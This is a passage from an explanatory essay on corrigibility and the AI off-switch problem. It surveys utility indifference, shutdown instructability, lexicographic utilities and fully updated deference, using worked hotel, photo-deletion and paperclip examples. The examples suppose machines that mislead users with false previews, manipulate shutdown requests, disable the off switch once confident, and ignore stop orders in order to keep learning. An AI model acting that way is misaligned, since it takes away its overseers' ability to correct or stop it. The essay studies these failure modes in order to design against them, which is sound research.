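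It also matters whether R disobeys by refusing to act or by refusing to stop. The guide dog disobeys by staying on the pavement, and in all three benchmarks, refusing means not doing something. H can usually argue with a robot that has refused to act, or do the job herself. A robot that refuses to stop may do irreversible damage before she can do either. So someone could accept all the evidence from these benchmarks and still want R to obey every order to stop. The toddler example is difficult for that view because the car disobeys by continuing to drive.

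Both sides can accept the theorems, but they disagree about the assumptions. Those who favour disobedience assume that R's model includes what H cares about and describes her mistakes reasonably well. Those who favour obedience reject this, at least for the machines we know how to build. They assume that when H's order conflicts with R's estimate of what she wants, her order is usually the better guide. Those who favour disobedience reject that because R's estimate can draw on all her earlier orders and on information about dangers she can't see.

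## The case for making obedience a requirement in its own right

The wheelchair user had to repeat her order every week because R's model left out ramps. If the model had been right, she would rarely have needed to correct R. People most need to correct a machine when its values or beliefs are wrong, so a machine that obeys only when those values and beliefs give it reason to is likely to disobey at those times. On this view, obedience should not depend on the machine being right about anything else.

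Soares and colleagues use an example to explain why uncertainty about the goal isn't enough. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and let it find out what satisfies them. If it does anything alarming, they plan to tell it that they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about what its goal requires but not about the rule it uses to work that out, which contains the mistake. In an assistance game, the rule consists of R's prior over θ and its model of how H behaves.

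Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. An agent that would still gain by misleading its programmers has a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building in a cooling unit. They want a design that never has the incentive, and they consider failing to produce one reason enough to abandon a project.

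### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues give four criteria for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

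They then study shutdown as a small test case and list five conditions for the agent's utility function. The function should give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, but no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also ensure that any new agents it builds obey the button, and it should otherwise pursue its normal task.

The condition against causing the button press is included because an agent that wanted to be shut down might do something harmful to make people press the button. Thorstad omits this condition from his own version of the problem because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

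### Utility indifference

The most direct approach is to pay R for shutting down when H tells it to. The difficulty is choosing the amount.

Suppose R earns one point for each of 1,000 files it deletes, and H will look at a preview before deciding whether to let it start. If the preview is accurate, she has a 0.5 chance of typing "stop". R could lower this to 0.1 with a misleading preview or raise it to 0.9 with alarming pop-up messages. Either trick takes R as long as deleting ten files. If she types "stop" and R shuts down, R receives c points. The table shows R's expected score.

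| R's first move | c = 0 | c = 1,000 | c = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest preview | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Misleading preview | 891 | 991 | 1,091 |
| Alarming pop-ups | 99 | 999 | 1,899 |

R misleads H to keep her from typing "stop" if there is no payment, and alarms her into typing it if the payment is 2,000. Soares and colleagues prove the general result: R will use a trick that makes shutdown less likely if the payment is low enough, and one that makes shutdown more likely if the payment is high enough. Here, R gives an honest preview only if the payment c is between 977.5 and 1,002.5. If the tricks took no time, only a payment of exactly 1,000 would remove the incentive to use them.

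For this simple case, they suggest setting c equal to the highest score R could get if nobody pressed the button. R then expects the same score either way, which is why the method is called utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the more general aim of building a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to preserve the switch, but should not want to prevent or cause its use.

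Utility indifference makes R plan as though a "stop" will never come, because R loses nothing if one does. Suppose R could hand the job to a background process that is slightly faster but that nobody can stop. R uses the process because it is the better choice if H lets the job run. If she then types "stop", R shuts itself down, but the process goes on deleting her photographs. For the same reason, R won't put any effort into maintaining a part of the off switch that matters only during a shutdown. So utility indifference can fail the third and fourth criteria.

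Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong applied a similar idea to machines that learn by trial and error, so that repeated interruptions would not distort what they learn. *The Veto Variable* points out that their guarantee holds only for particular learning algorithms and only in the long run.

### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor proposed a version in 2016 that makes R prepare for shutdown. R evaluates each plan in two imagined worlds, one in which H lets it carry on and one in which she tells it to stop, and adds the two scores:

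E[normal reward | do(H lets R carry on)] + E[shutdown reward | do(H says stop)]

The "do" means that we set H's instruction by hand, as we did to test for response incentives, so R's behaviour can't make either world more likely. In the second world, R loses points if it or anything it has created keeps running. If the background process gains R 10 points in the first world and loses it 1,000 in the second, R won't use the process. R also has a reason to keep the switch working.

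Neither kind of indifference gives R a reason to inform H. Both remove the path from R's first decision to H's instruction, so R ignores how that decision affects what she types. If a misleading preview takes a second less to prepare than an honest one, R will show her the misleading one.

Carey and Everitt give an example of the harm this can do. A person is equally likely to want or not want a shutdown, and manipulation can prevent her from asking for one she wants. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her because doing so slightly increases their normal reward. They then obey whatever she says. Her expected utility is −1/4, so she would have been better off shutting the agent down at the start, which is worth 0.

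### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the other end. They first define the behaviour they want and then ask which algorithms produce it. In their model, R makes a decision, H sees some of the results and either asks for shutdown or doesn't, and R makes a second decision. R counts as shut down only if every helper it has created has shut down too. Write U for H's utility and U₀ for what it would be if R shut down, with 0 as a neutral level. R is **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

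- **Obedience:** if H asks for shutdown, R shuts down with probability 1. This includes situations in which she would not normally have asked.
- **Vigilance:** H asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can see, she would be better off with it on average. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution:** shutdown would not leave H below the neutral level on average, so E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Vigilance is a condition on H's behaviour, but R has to ensure it. If R's misleading preview keeps H from asking for a shutdown she needs, R has failed this condition even if it obeys every order she gives.

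Caution closes a different loophole, in which R avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose R starts by moving all of H's photographs into temporary storage that disappears if R stops. H may wish she had never started the job, but she now has a good reason not to type "stop", even though R has not disobeyed or deceived her.

The three conditions guarantee that H's expected utility is at least 0. We can prove this by dividing the situations she might face into two groups, according to what she can see.

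In the first group, she would be better off on average if R shut down. Vigilance means that she asks for shutdown, and obedience means that she gets it, so her expected utility is the same as E[U₀] for that situation. In the second group, she does at least as well on average with R's actual behaviour as she would if it shut down, because otherwise the situation would belong to the first group. Averaging over both groups gives

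E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is the caution condition. Without it, the proof would show only that H does at least as well as she would if R shut down, and R could have made both outcomes terrible.

Carey and Everitt apply this to the chatbot that tries to keep people talking. They calculate that a policy of neither manipulating nor disobeying the user has an expected utility of 1/2. For example, suppose she is equally likely to value the conversation at +1 or −1, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks, it continues when the conversation is worth +1 and stops when it is worth −1, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2. If it always kept her talking, the average would be 0.

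The definition covers most of what Soares and colleagues asked for, since it requires shutdown to happen and to include R's helpers. It covers manipulation only in part. It forbids R to trick H out of a shutdown she needs, but it would allow R to manipulate her into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the overall effect was good for her.

Carey and Everitt define the property by what R does, whereas Soares and colleagues also care about what R tries to do. Carey and Everitt's definition lets people test for the property without looking inside R. A test result applies only to R's interaction with a particular person, though, so R could pass with an attentive user and fail with a distracted one.

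### Shutting down without being asked

An assistant that knows what H wants may not need her to say "stop". Carey and Everitt call R **shutdown aligned** if it shuts down, whether or not H asks, whenever shutdown would be better for her on average given what she can see. If R is also cautious, the same proof shows that her expected utility is at least 0. She also doesn't have to watch R all the time.

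But shutdown alignment allows some strange behaviour. A chatbot could confuse its users so thoroughly that they always ask for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would end every conversation that should end, so it would be shutdown aligned. But if a user's only wish is for the chatbot to do as she says, it would disobey her every time, and she would get −1 instead of the 0 she would have got from shutdown.

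This chatbot fails Alexander Turner's test of whether a machine is **non-obstructive**, meaning that a person would do at least as well with it running as with it shut down, even if she had wanted something else and acted accordingly. Turner suggested that this property is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible machines, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to get it. Carey and Everitt prove a version of Dennis's suggestion. R is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to H's wishes and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. If R is even occasionally disobedient, H could have had wishes that would make her worse off with R than without it.

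CIRL aims at shutdown alignment, and Carey and Everitt give an example of how that can go wrong. H wants one of three options, and R can manipulate her before she says which. R believes that manipulation makes her name the next option on the list, so it can work out what she wants by counting back one. Manipulation also brings a small benefit in this example, so R manipulates her, corrects for the shift, and expects her utility to be more than 2/3. If manipulation actually has no effect on her answer, R picks the wrong option every time and her utility is −2/3. If R had left her alone and done what she asked, her utility would have been 2/3 whether or not R's belief was right.

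Under certain conditions, an R that aims to serve H will also obey her. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned R must let H give an accurate instruction, and then follow it, if R could not otherwise rule out that she needs it to shut down. The proof also assumes that R is cautious, controls whether it shuts down, and does not simply shut down every time. This supports the argument from uncertainty, but it falls short of full obedience, because R has to obey only the orders H actually gives. The proof leaves open what R would have done if she had given a different one.

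### The algorithm and what it needs to know

None of the earlier methods makes R shutdown instructable without strong assumptions, so Carey and Everitt propose a direct one. R maximises its expected reward among the policies that satisfy all three conditions:

maximise E[reward], subject to Pr(H is vigilant) = 1, Pr(shutdown | do(H asks for it)) = 1 and E[U₀] ≥ 0

If any policy satisfies the conditions, the algorithm returns one that does. The proof is immediate, because the constraints simply restate the definition.

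But to apply them, R needs to know when H would be better off with a shutdown, and that depends on her true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an engineer who had this function could program R to maximise it, and would have much less use for instructions. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people when engineers get this function wrong.

In practice, engineers would have to approximate the conditions. To help H stay vigilant, they could train R to describe the consequences of its plans, have AI advisers debate those plans, or look for lies with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. To make R cautious, they could penalise effects that are large or hard to reverse. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because vigilance with probability 1 is a very strict requirement.

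Obedience doesn't depend on H's values, but R still needs to understand what shutting down means. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say the system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

### Ranking deference above the task

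Nayebi gives R five separate utilities. Deference is part of what R is trying to achieve, and it has so much weight that no gain on the task can make up for losing it.

| Utility | How R scores |
|---|---|
| U₁: deference | +1 for waiting for H, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| U₂: access to the switch | Loses up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| U₃: truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells H is true, otherwise −1 |
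| U₄: low impact | Loses up to 1 for changing how well it could achieve various other goals |
| U₅: the task | Usefulness to H, between −B and B |

R maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each weight is greater than the next. The gaps between them must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅ / |c|

where c is the smallest penalty that R can receive for having an impact.

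In the hotel example, cancelling the booking is worth +10 or −30, so B is 30. If the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, the weights 123, 100, 62, 61 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. If R waits for H but lies to her, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst result on the task, it scores 123 − 62 − 61 − 30 = −30. If it acts alone and everything else goes perfectly, it scores −123 + 62 + 30 = −31. Waiting still scores higher, so R asks H about the booking even if it is certain that the booking is a mistake and that she answers at random.

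Nayebi proves that this works in general for a one-step off-switch game in which H and R may each see only part of the situation. Every optimal policy waits for H, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, has as little impact as possible and, within those limits, does the task as well as it can. Unlike the incentive Δ in the original off-switch game, this result doesn't require R to be uncertain or H to be rational. It does require that the first four utilities measure what they are supposed to, and that there is a known limit on how much the task can matter.

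The theorem doesn't guarantee that R is good for H. Suppose an action is worth −2 to her, shutdown is worth −1, and she approves everything. R waits, tells the truth, gets her approval and acts, which leaves her with −2. To show that she benefits, Nayebi has to add vigilance and caution as conditions and then use Carey and Everitt's proof.

R must also be unable to rewrite its own utilities. Nayebi proves that an agent with an ordinary reward would replace it with a larger constant if it could. The five utilities still add up to a single number, so R would have the same incentive if it could change them. In practice, Nayebi would hard-wire them. If someone else tampers with R, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do. However, checking R's behaviour over a limited number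 of steps is feasible.

A real system would have to learn the five utilities from data, and the learned versions would contain errors. For one step, Nayebi shows that the probability of R acting alone, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most

ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where ε combines the errors in R's utilities and its planning, and the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. (These are different from the incentive to defer.) The hotel weights give margins of 1, 3 and 1, so with ε = 0.01 the probability is at most about 2.3%.

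### Several steps

The guarantee becomes much weaker if R acts repeatedly. Breaking a rule now might lead to higher scores later, so each safety margin has to be larger than anything R could gain afterwards. The margins can be that large only if R gives future scores very little weight.

Nayebi puts the upper limit on the discount factor γ at about 1/3 in the most favourable case, unless designers also cap the rewards. At γ = 1/3, a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% of its value. The paper's definitions seem to require an even lower limit, because the third margin is less than α₄ but must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The first four weights alone add up to more than 4α₄, so γ would have to be below 1/9. Nayebi suggests capping rewards when γ is higher, but does not work out how this would change the margins.

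The limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of steps, because it includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each step. Even at γ = 0.3, ten steps multiply the original error by more than 72,000, so the limit is useful only if that error is tiny. Otherwise, the proof can't rule out frequent failures, though R might not actually fail that often.

The claim that H benefits over many steps is even weaker. It requires the worst expected task utility in any round, provided R has followed the rules, to be at least B. But B is the most any round can be worth, so every round would have to achieve the maximum, and the formula would then allow no error. R does keep all the rules over many steps if the learned utilities and the planning are perfect and the margins are large enough. For a learned system, the one-step result is more informative.

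### Utilities with no common scale

Nayebi's weights can protect deference only because the task's value is limited. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains what goes wrong without that limit.

Suppose R gets a bonus of 1,000 for complying with "stop" and one point for each file it deletes. R stops if 600 files are left but carries on if 5,000 are left. A larger bonus only raises the number of files needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every way of complying would then be worth infinity and R couldn't choose between them.

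Benavoli and colleagues propose giving each option two scores, one for compliance and one for the task. R compares the compliance scores first and uses the task scores only to break ties. An option that scores (1, 400) therefore beats one that scores (0, 1,000,000) but loses to one that scores (1, 500). This is called a lexicographic utility because dictionaries order words this way, by the first letter and then the second. It is non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of small gains on the task can outweigh a lower compliance score.

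The compliance score has to depend on what H says, so that R prefers to be off when she has said "stop" and on when she hasn't. Benavoli and colleagues warn that R might not learn this from examples of her choices. If the examples left out her instructions, R would learn to favour whichever state she had chosen more often, and would then try to prevent or cause shutdowns against her wishes. They therefore suggest building in the compliance score and letting R learn only her preferences about the task.

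Strict priority causes trouble when R can't be certain of complying. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee. They consider shutdown easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But if R had a one-in-a-million chance of missing a message and could reduce that chance by checking again, under strict priority it would keep checking and never delete a file. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement such a utility to future work.

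Their argument for incomplete preferences concerns people's choices. Suppose R repeatedly asks H to choose between a cheap hotel and one near her mother. She cares about both money and family but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she has to answer, she may choose the cheap hotel on Monday and the other on Friday. R will conclude that she makes mistakes, although she knows what she values. As we saw, a robot that is certain of the goal has no incentive to defer to someone who makes mistakes.

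Benavoli and colleagues would let H say that she can't compare two options. R keeps a separate score for each thing she values, and treats one option as better only if none of its scores is lower and at least one is higher. Then, if H is rational, no option is better than waiting for her. This result is weaker than the original off-switch theorem's for an uncertain R, because acting without waiting may also be an option that no other option beats. They add that companies usually train language models on forced choices, in which a person must say which of two answers is better.

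The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it won't give anything up to avoid a shutdown that only shortens its run. *The Veto Variable* notes that this doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this design can make the agent worse at its task. It also argues that the agent would fall short of corrigibility, because it treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed.

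### What obedience costs

If H tells R to stop a job that would have helped her, an obedient R stops and she loses the benefit. Nayebi's R also asks before it does anything, even when H is a poor judge. In the hotel example, asking would leave her 0.3 worse off on average if she gave the wrong answer 45% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that R is useful. An R that always shut down immediately, and was harmless when it did, would satisfy all of Carey and Everitt's conditions and never do any work. Their algorithm avoids this where it can, because it looks for the most rewarding policy that meets the conditions. Requiring obedience also sacrifices less if the requirement covers only orders to stop. If R wrongly stops deleting photographs, H can restart it, but if it wrongly continues, she may lose her edited copies for good.

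Supervision is harder to provide. If H goes to bed while R is working, she can't tell it to stop when something goes wrong. She could ask it to shut down for the night, which would count as vigilance, but then R would do nothing until morning. Carey and Everitt accept that constant supervision may be impractical. Shutdown alignment needs less of it, but doesn't protect H if R misunderstands what she wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how to decide when to use limited human oversight. More information about R's plans would also help, because H could be vigilant while requesting fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

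Another danger is that R will obey a bad order. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It describes as unsolved the problem of designing corrigible agents that also have ethical limits. Carey and Everitt agree that designers must sometimes restrict what users can make a system do.

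A requirement that covers only shutdown avoids many of these cases, since nobody can use it to order R to attack someone. But stopping can still do harm if R is flying an aeroplane. Benavoli and colleagues answer that the people who build the surrounding systems must make shutdown safe, by keeping a qualified pilot on board or providing a safe state that the machine can enter by itself.

This also changes the example of the toddler in the driverless car. She may press the switch far too often, but Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance allows unnecessary requests. If she also presses it whenever she needs to, and the car can always pull over safely, their theorem still applies, even if she stops the car so often that it never reaches preschool. If the switch would stop the car in the middle of a motorway, the theorem doesn't support letting her use it. Even the caution condition may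 be too weak here, because it requires only that shutdown is harmless on average, and a car could meet it while occasionally stopping somewhere deadly.

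## What happens to deference when the machine learns more or starts from a wrong model

Advocates of built-in obedience doubt that R's uncertainty will last or cover the right things. A good assistant keeps learning about H, so the uncertainty that gives it a reason to defer should shrink. This may do no harm if R learns the truth, but if R's model rules out the truth, R can become just as confident and be wrong.

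### How confidence reduces deference

In the hotel example, cancelling the second booking is worth +10 to H if the booking is a mistake and −30 if the room is for her mother. Let p be the probability R gives to a mistake and ε the chance that H gives the wrong answer. Then

value of cancelling = 10p − 30(1 − p)

value of asking = 10p(1 − ε) − 30(1 − p)ε

Asking is better if

ε < 30(1 − p) / (10p + 30(1 − p))

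This formula applies only when p is above 0.75, because below that, R would rather do nothing than cancel. The table shows how the highest acceptable error rate and the incentive to defer, Δ, fall as R becomes more confident.

| p | Value of cancelling | R asks if H's error rate is below | Δ if H never errs | Δ if H errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 43% | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 25% | 3 | 2.4 |
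| 0.95 | 8 | 14% | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 3% | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 0 | −0.5 |

At p = 1, as before, any chance of a mistake by H makes waiting worse than acting.

One piece of evidence can move R from the top of the table to p = 0.99. R starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the booking is a mistake. Suppose it finds an email in which H's mother says she will be abroad that week, and such an email is 25 times as likely if the booking is a mistake. The odds rise to 100 to 1, and R will cancel without asking unless H is right more than 97% of the time.

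When R is nearly certain, the limit on ε is roughly 3(1 − p), where 3 is the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so halving R's remaining doubt halves the error rate it will accept. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds an almost linear relationship of this kind for an agent that can ask a human for help but doesn't know which of two games it is playing. A larger possible loss makes R keep deferring at higher levels of certainty. If H lost 300 instead of 30 from a wrong cancellation, the limit at p = 0.99 would be 23%.

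### Learning without asking

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn, R's incentive to wait may disappear if it has a source of information other than H's decision.

Suppose H gives the right answer 90% of the time, but R could find it 95% of the time by searching her old messages. Asking H is worth 8 − 14 × 0.1 = 6.6. Disabling the switch and acting on the search result is worth 8 − 14 × 0.05 = 7.3, so R disables the switch.

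R wouldn't ask H after the search either. R would put the probability that the booking is a mistake at about 99% or 17%, depending on what it found, and in both cases H's error rate is too high for her answer to be worth having. If H never made mistakes, asking her would be worth 8, and no search could be worth more.

If R's numbers are right, H gains 0.7 on average when R bypasses H. The example is worrying only if R is wrong about what it can learn from its search.

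### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call a general version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. If it expects that people would achieve more than half the possible value on their own, letting them switch it off is the best of these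 options.

MIRI points out that the machine can instead refuse to shut down, find out which theory is true and act on it, which gets the full value. So the machine asks people their favourite colour, hears "red", and fills the universe with red paperclips, because none of its theories allowed for people not wanting paperclips at all.

The machine can start to resist before it finishes learning. Yudkowsky argues that it can foresee when it will have all the available evidence, and will protect itself now so that it can act later.

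A designer might try to prevent this by giving the machine uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. But, as we saw, such a machine acts as though the average reward were certain, so it has no reason to listen to anyone. A post called *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* therefore suggests that we should think about how much a machine expects to learn, which it defines as

E[KL(belief at time t + m ‖ belief at time t)]

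KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. By this measure, if H is right 90% of the time in the hotel example, R expects to learn 0.36 bits from her answer at p = 0.8 but only about 0.025 bits at p = 0.99. At p = 0.8, R's uncertainty about the booking is 0.72 bits, which is the most it can expect to learn about it from all sources combined. The amount it expects to learn at each further step must therefore eventually fall towards zero.

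### An error in the reward formula

R can also ignore H while R is still uncertain, if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single sign error causes this.

R can take a safe action worth 1 to H or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. H knows θ and tells R what to do. In 10% of cases, the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus, so R believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

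The faulty R has the right prior over θ and learns from H's orders. But its model rates the risky action as better for both values of θ, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and H then loses 50 whatever she says. She gains at most 2 in the other 95%, so her expected reward is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Suppose H can order R to shut down after it has started the risky action but before it has done any damage. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty R thinks carrying on is worth at least 2, so it ignores the order. It assumes that H chooses at random less than 1% of the time, and it interprets her order as one of those random choices.

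H does better if the programmers hard-code R to obey a shutdown order and change nothing else. She can tell R to take the safe action, then order a shutdown if it starts the risky one. She gets 1 from a working R and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The faulty R still has the wrong formula, but it no longer uses the formula to decide whether to stop.

This protection fails if R can avoid the point where H gives the order. The table shows the results for several versions of the game.

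| Version of the game | What the faulty R does | H's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| R decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Carries on | Negative |
| R must obey the order | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| R must obey, but can find a route on which H never gets to give the order | Takes that route | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working R | 0 |
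| The same, with a reward for shutting down that matches what R expects from carrying on, and a small cost for avoiding the order | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, with a small gain for avoiding the order | Avoids the order | Negative |

The last two versions use a simple form of utility indifference. Whether this protects H depends on a trivial cost or benefit, such as whether R can find another use for the parts of its shutdown button. Carey considers making R exactly indifferent and having it defer to H whenever two options tie. But R would then defer to her every time it could affect the chance of a shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

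The example shows that a robot can be uncertain about θ and attentive to H, as a value learner is usually described, and still ignore an order to stop. This is consistent with the theorems about deference, which assume that R has the correct belief about the reward. Carey chose the 10% and the −50 himself, so the example isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

Carey also shows how a wrong model can go undetected during the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which R obeys H for a while and checks whether it could have predicted her orders. Suppose a train has one carriage with a ramp and one without, and R's software records both as "a seat on the 9:15". H always orders the carriage with the ramp. R predicts "a seat on the 9:15" every time, passes its own test, and then books her into the carriage without the ramp from then on. If R's software also recorded shutting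 down and some other action as the same thing, R could ignore every shutdown order and believe that it was doing what she wanted.

### A small part that has to work

Some part of R has to work if H is to stop it. Carey wants that part to be small and simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, instead of including R's whole prior, its reward formula and its way of classifying actions. He proposes a module that watches for shutdown commands, and sets three conditions for the rest of the system:

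1. The module can override R's actions.
2. R has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. R has a small incentive to keep it.

All three have to hold even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. Carey thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible, but he doesn't describe one.

The first condition is the easiest to meet, because hard-coding achieves it. The second is difficult because R can use the faulty part of its program to decide how to treat the part that works, as it does in the version where it finds a way around the order. Nayebi's separate score for access to the switch is one way to address this problem.

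### Does a confident machine need correction?

One reply is that a machine that knows what H wants no longer needs her to correct it. A comment on the post about information gain makes this argument about a machine that has learned from a good enough prior. It describes such a machine, which might prevent people from shutting it down, as "aligned but not corrigible".

Carey and Everitt prove a version of this claim. A CIRL agent will shut down whenever H needs it to, provided that H never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need and that the agent has learned her values from what it observes, knows what she can see, and controls whether it shuts down. Under these conditions, H doesn't depend on R's uncertainty for protection.

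In the hotel example, suppose H errs 10% of the time and R is correct to put p at 0.99. Cancelling is worth 9.6 and asking is worth 8.88, so H gains 0.72 if R cancels without asking. But suppose R's model has a fault and the correct probability, given the evidence, is 0.8. Cancelling is then worth 2 and asking is worth 6.6, so H loses 4.6 if R cancels without asking. If the chance of such a fault is more than about 14%, H is better off with an assistant that always asks. R can't calculate this risk if its model doesn't allow for the fault.

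Stuart Russell argues that small errors in the machine's prior don't matter. If the prior excludes a person's true goal but includes one that would still get her 99.9% of the possible value, she will probably do far better than she could by herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that under any learning rule we currently know how to state, a machine that has learned all it can will aim at something far from what people value.

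Russell's claim is correct as he states it, because he measures the error by how much H loses. But programmers can't judge that loss from the size of a mistake in the code. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single character, and H loses 50 because of it.

### Can the prior be broad enough?

Russell's main objection to the paperclip story is that the machine could be certain of such a bad goal only if somebody had given every other goal a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever H does. A designer can avoid this by giving every goal a probability above zero.

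This can help a great deal. Suppose R initially gives a probability of only one in a million to the room being for H's mother. H is right 90% of the time, so each time she objects to the cancellation, the odds that it is for her mother go up by a factor of nine. After six objections, R would leave the booking alone. (This assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she repeats an objection because of the same misunderstanding, R learns nothing new.)

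The robot, R, would override the human's first five objections, and it wouldn't ask her at all unless she made fewer than about three mistakes in a million. A broad prior lets R recover from an error but may not make it defer early enough to prevent harm.

The prior also has to allow for the kind of error R's model actually contains. In Carey's game, adding more values of θ wouldn't help if the formula still had a plus sign. Suppose instead that R allows a 10% chance that the sign should be a minus, and expects H to give the wrong order 1% of the time. When she tells it to take the safe action, the probability it assigns to the risky one being worth −50 to her rises from 5% to 84%. R now values the risky action at about −38 and does as she says. The same order had no effect on the faulty R, and it corrects this one only because somebody thought of the possible mistake in advance.

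Carey replies that R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer could reason exactly about all possible worlds and goals. Engineers would have to use approximations, which would need to be free of bugs and still let R learn what matters in situations nobody had foreseen.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that even a prior over every possible utility function would be incomplete. Assistance games assume that H has a utility function, which R doesn't know. If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some values can't be compared on a common scale, H may not have one. Every function R considered would then be wrong, and broadening the prior wouldn't fix that, though an approximation might still serve H well enough.

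Russell also objects to the complaint that value learning only replaces the problem of writing down human values with the problem of writing down a rule for learning them. He compares it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, but argues that if the programmers leave out a line of the rule, the machine will not let them put it back.

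### Does the human remain informative?

A third reply is that R never becomes completely certain, so it always has something to learn from H. Russell maintains that R will announce its plan and wait unless it already knows what she will decide. He argues that this also applies to MIRI's example, because staying on to gather information is an action, and R should ask if it isn't sure that H would allow it. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem.

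This argument works if H is rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, R stops asking long before it is certain, as the table for the hotel example shows. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain.

H might also remain informative because she keeps giving R new tasks. But if R expects to keep learning from her, it has a reason to stay switched on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* illustrates this with an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. R proposes the first of two possible actions, and H tells it to shut down. R learns that the first action is harmful, but 99 rounds are left and the second action might be good. If R thinks there is an even chance that the second action is worth 1 per round, and it can choose to do nothing if H rejects that action, staying on is worth 49.5 on average.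 R therefore ignores the order, waits for the next round and proposes the second action.

The post suggests letting H answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". She would say "wait" if another action might be worth trying, so "shut down" would mean that no other action was, and R would have no reason to stay on. The post also says that the disobedient R in this game is fairly safe, because it pauses instead of taking the action H rejected.

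If R's model is wrong, R can misread even very informative behaviour from H. The wheelchair user gave R new evidence every week, and R treated it all as noise. One comment on the post argues that R can cope with an irrational H if it knows exactly how she is irrational, and that the real problem is a wrong model of her behaviour or a wrong prior over her values. The reply agrees that this problem is severe and suggests that R could keep several models of how people behave, since any one model will probably contain errors.

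### What would settle the question

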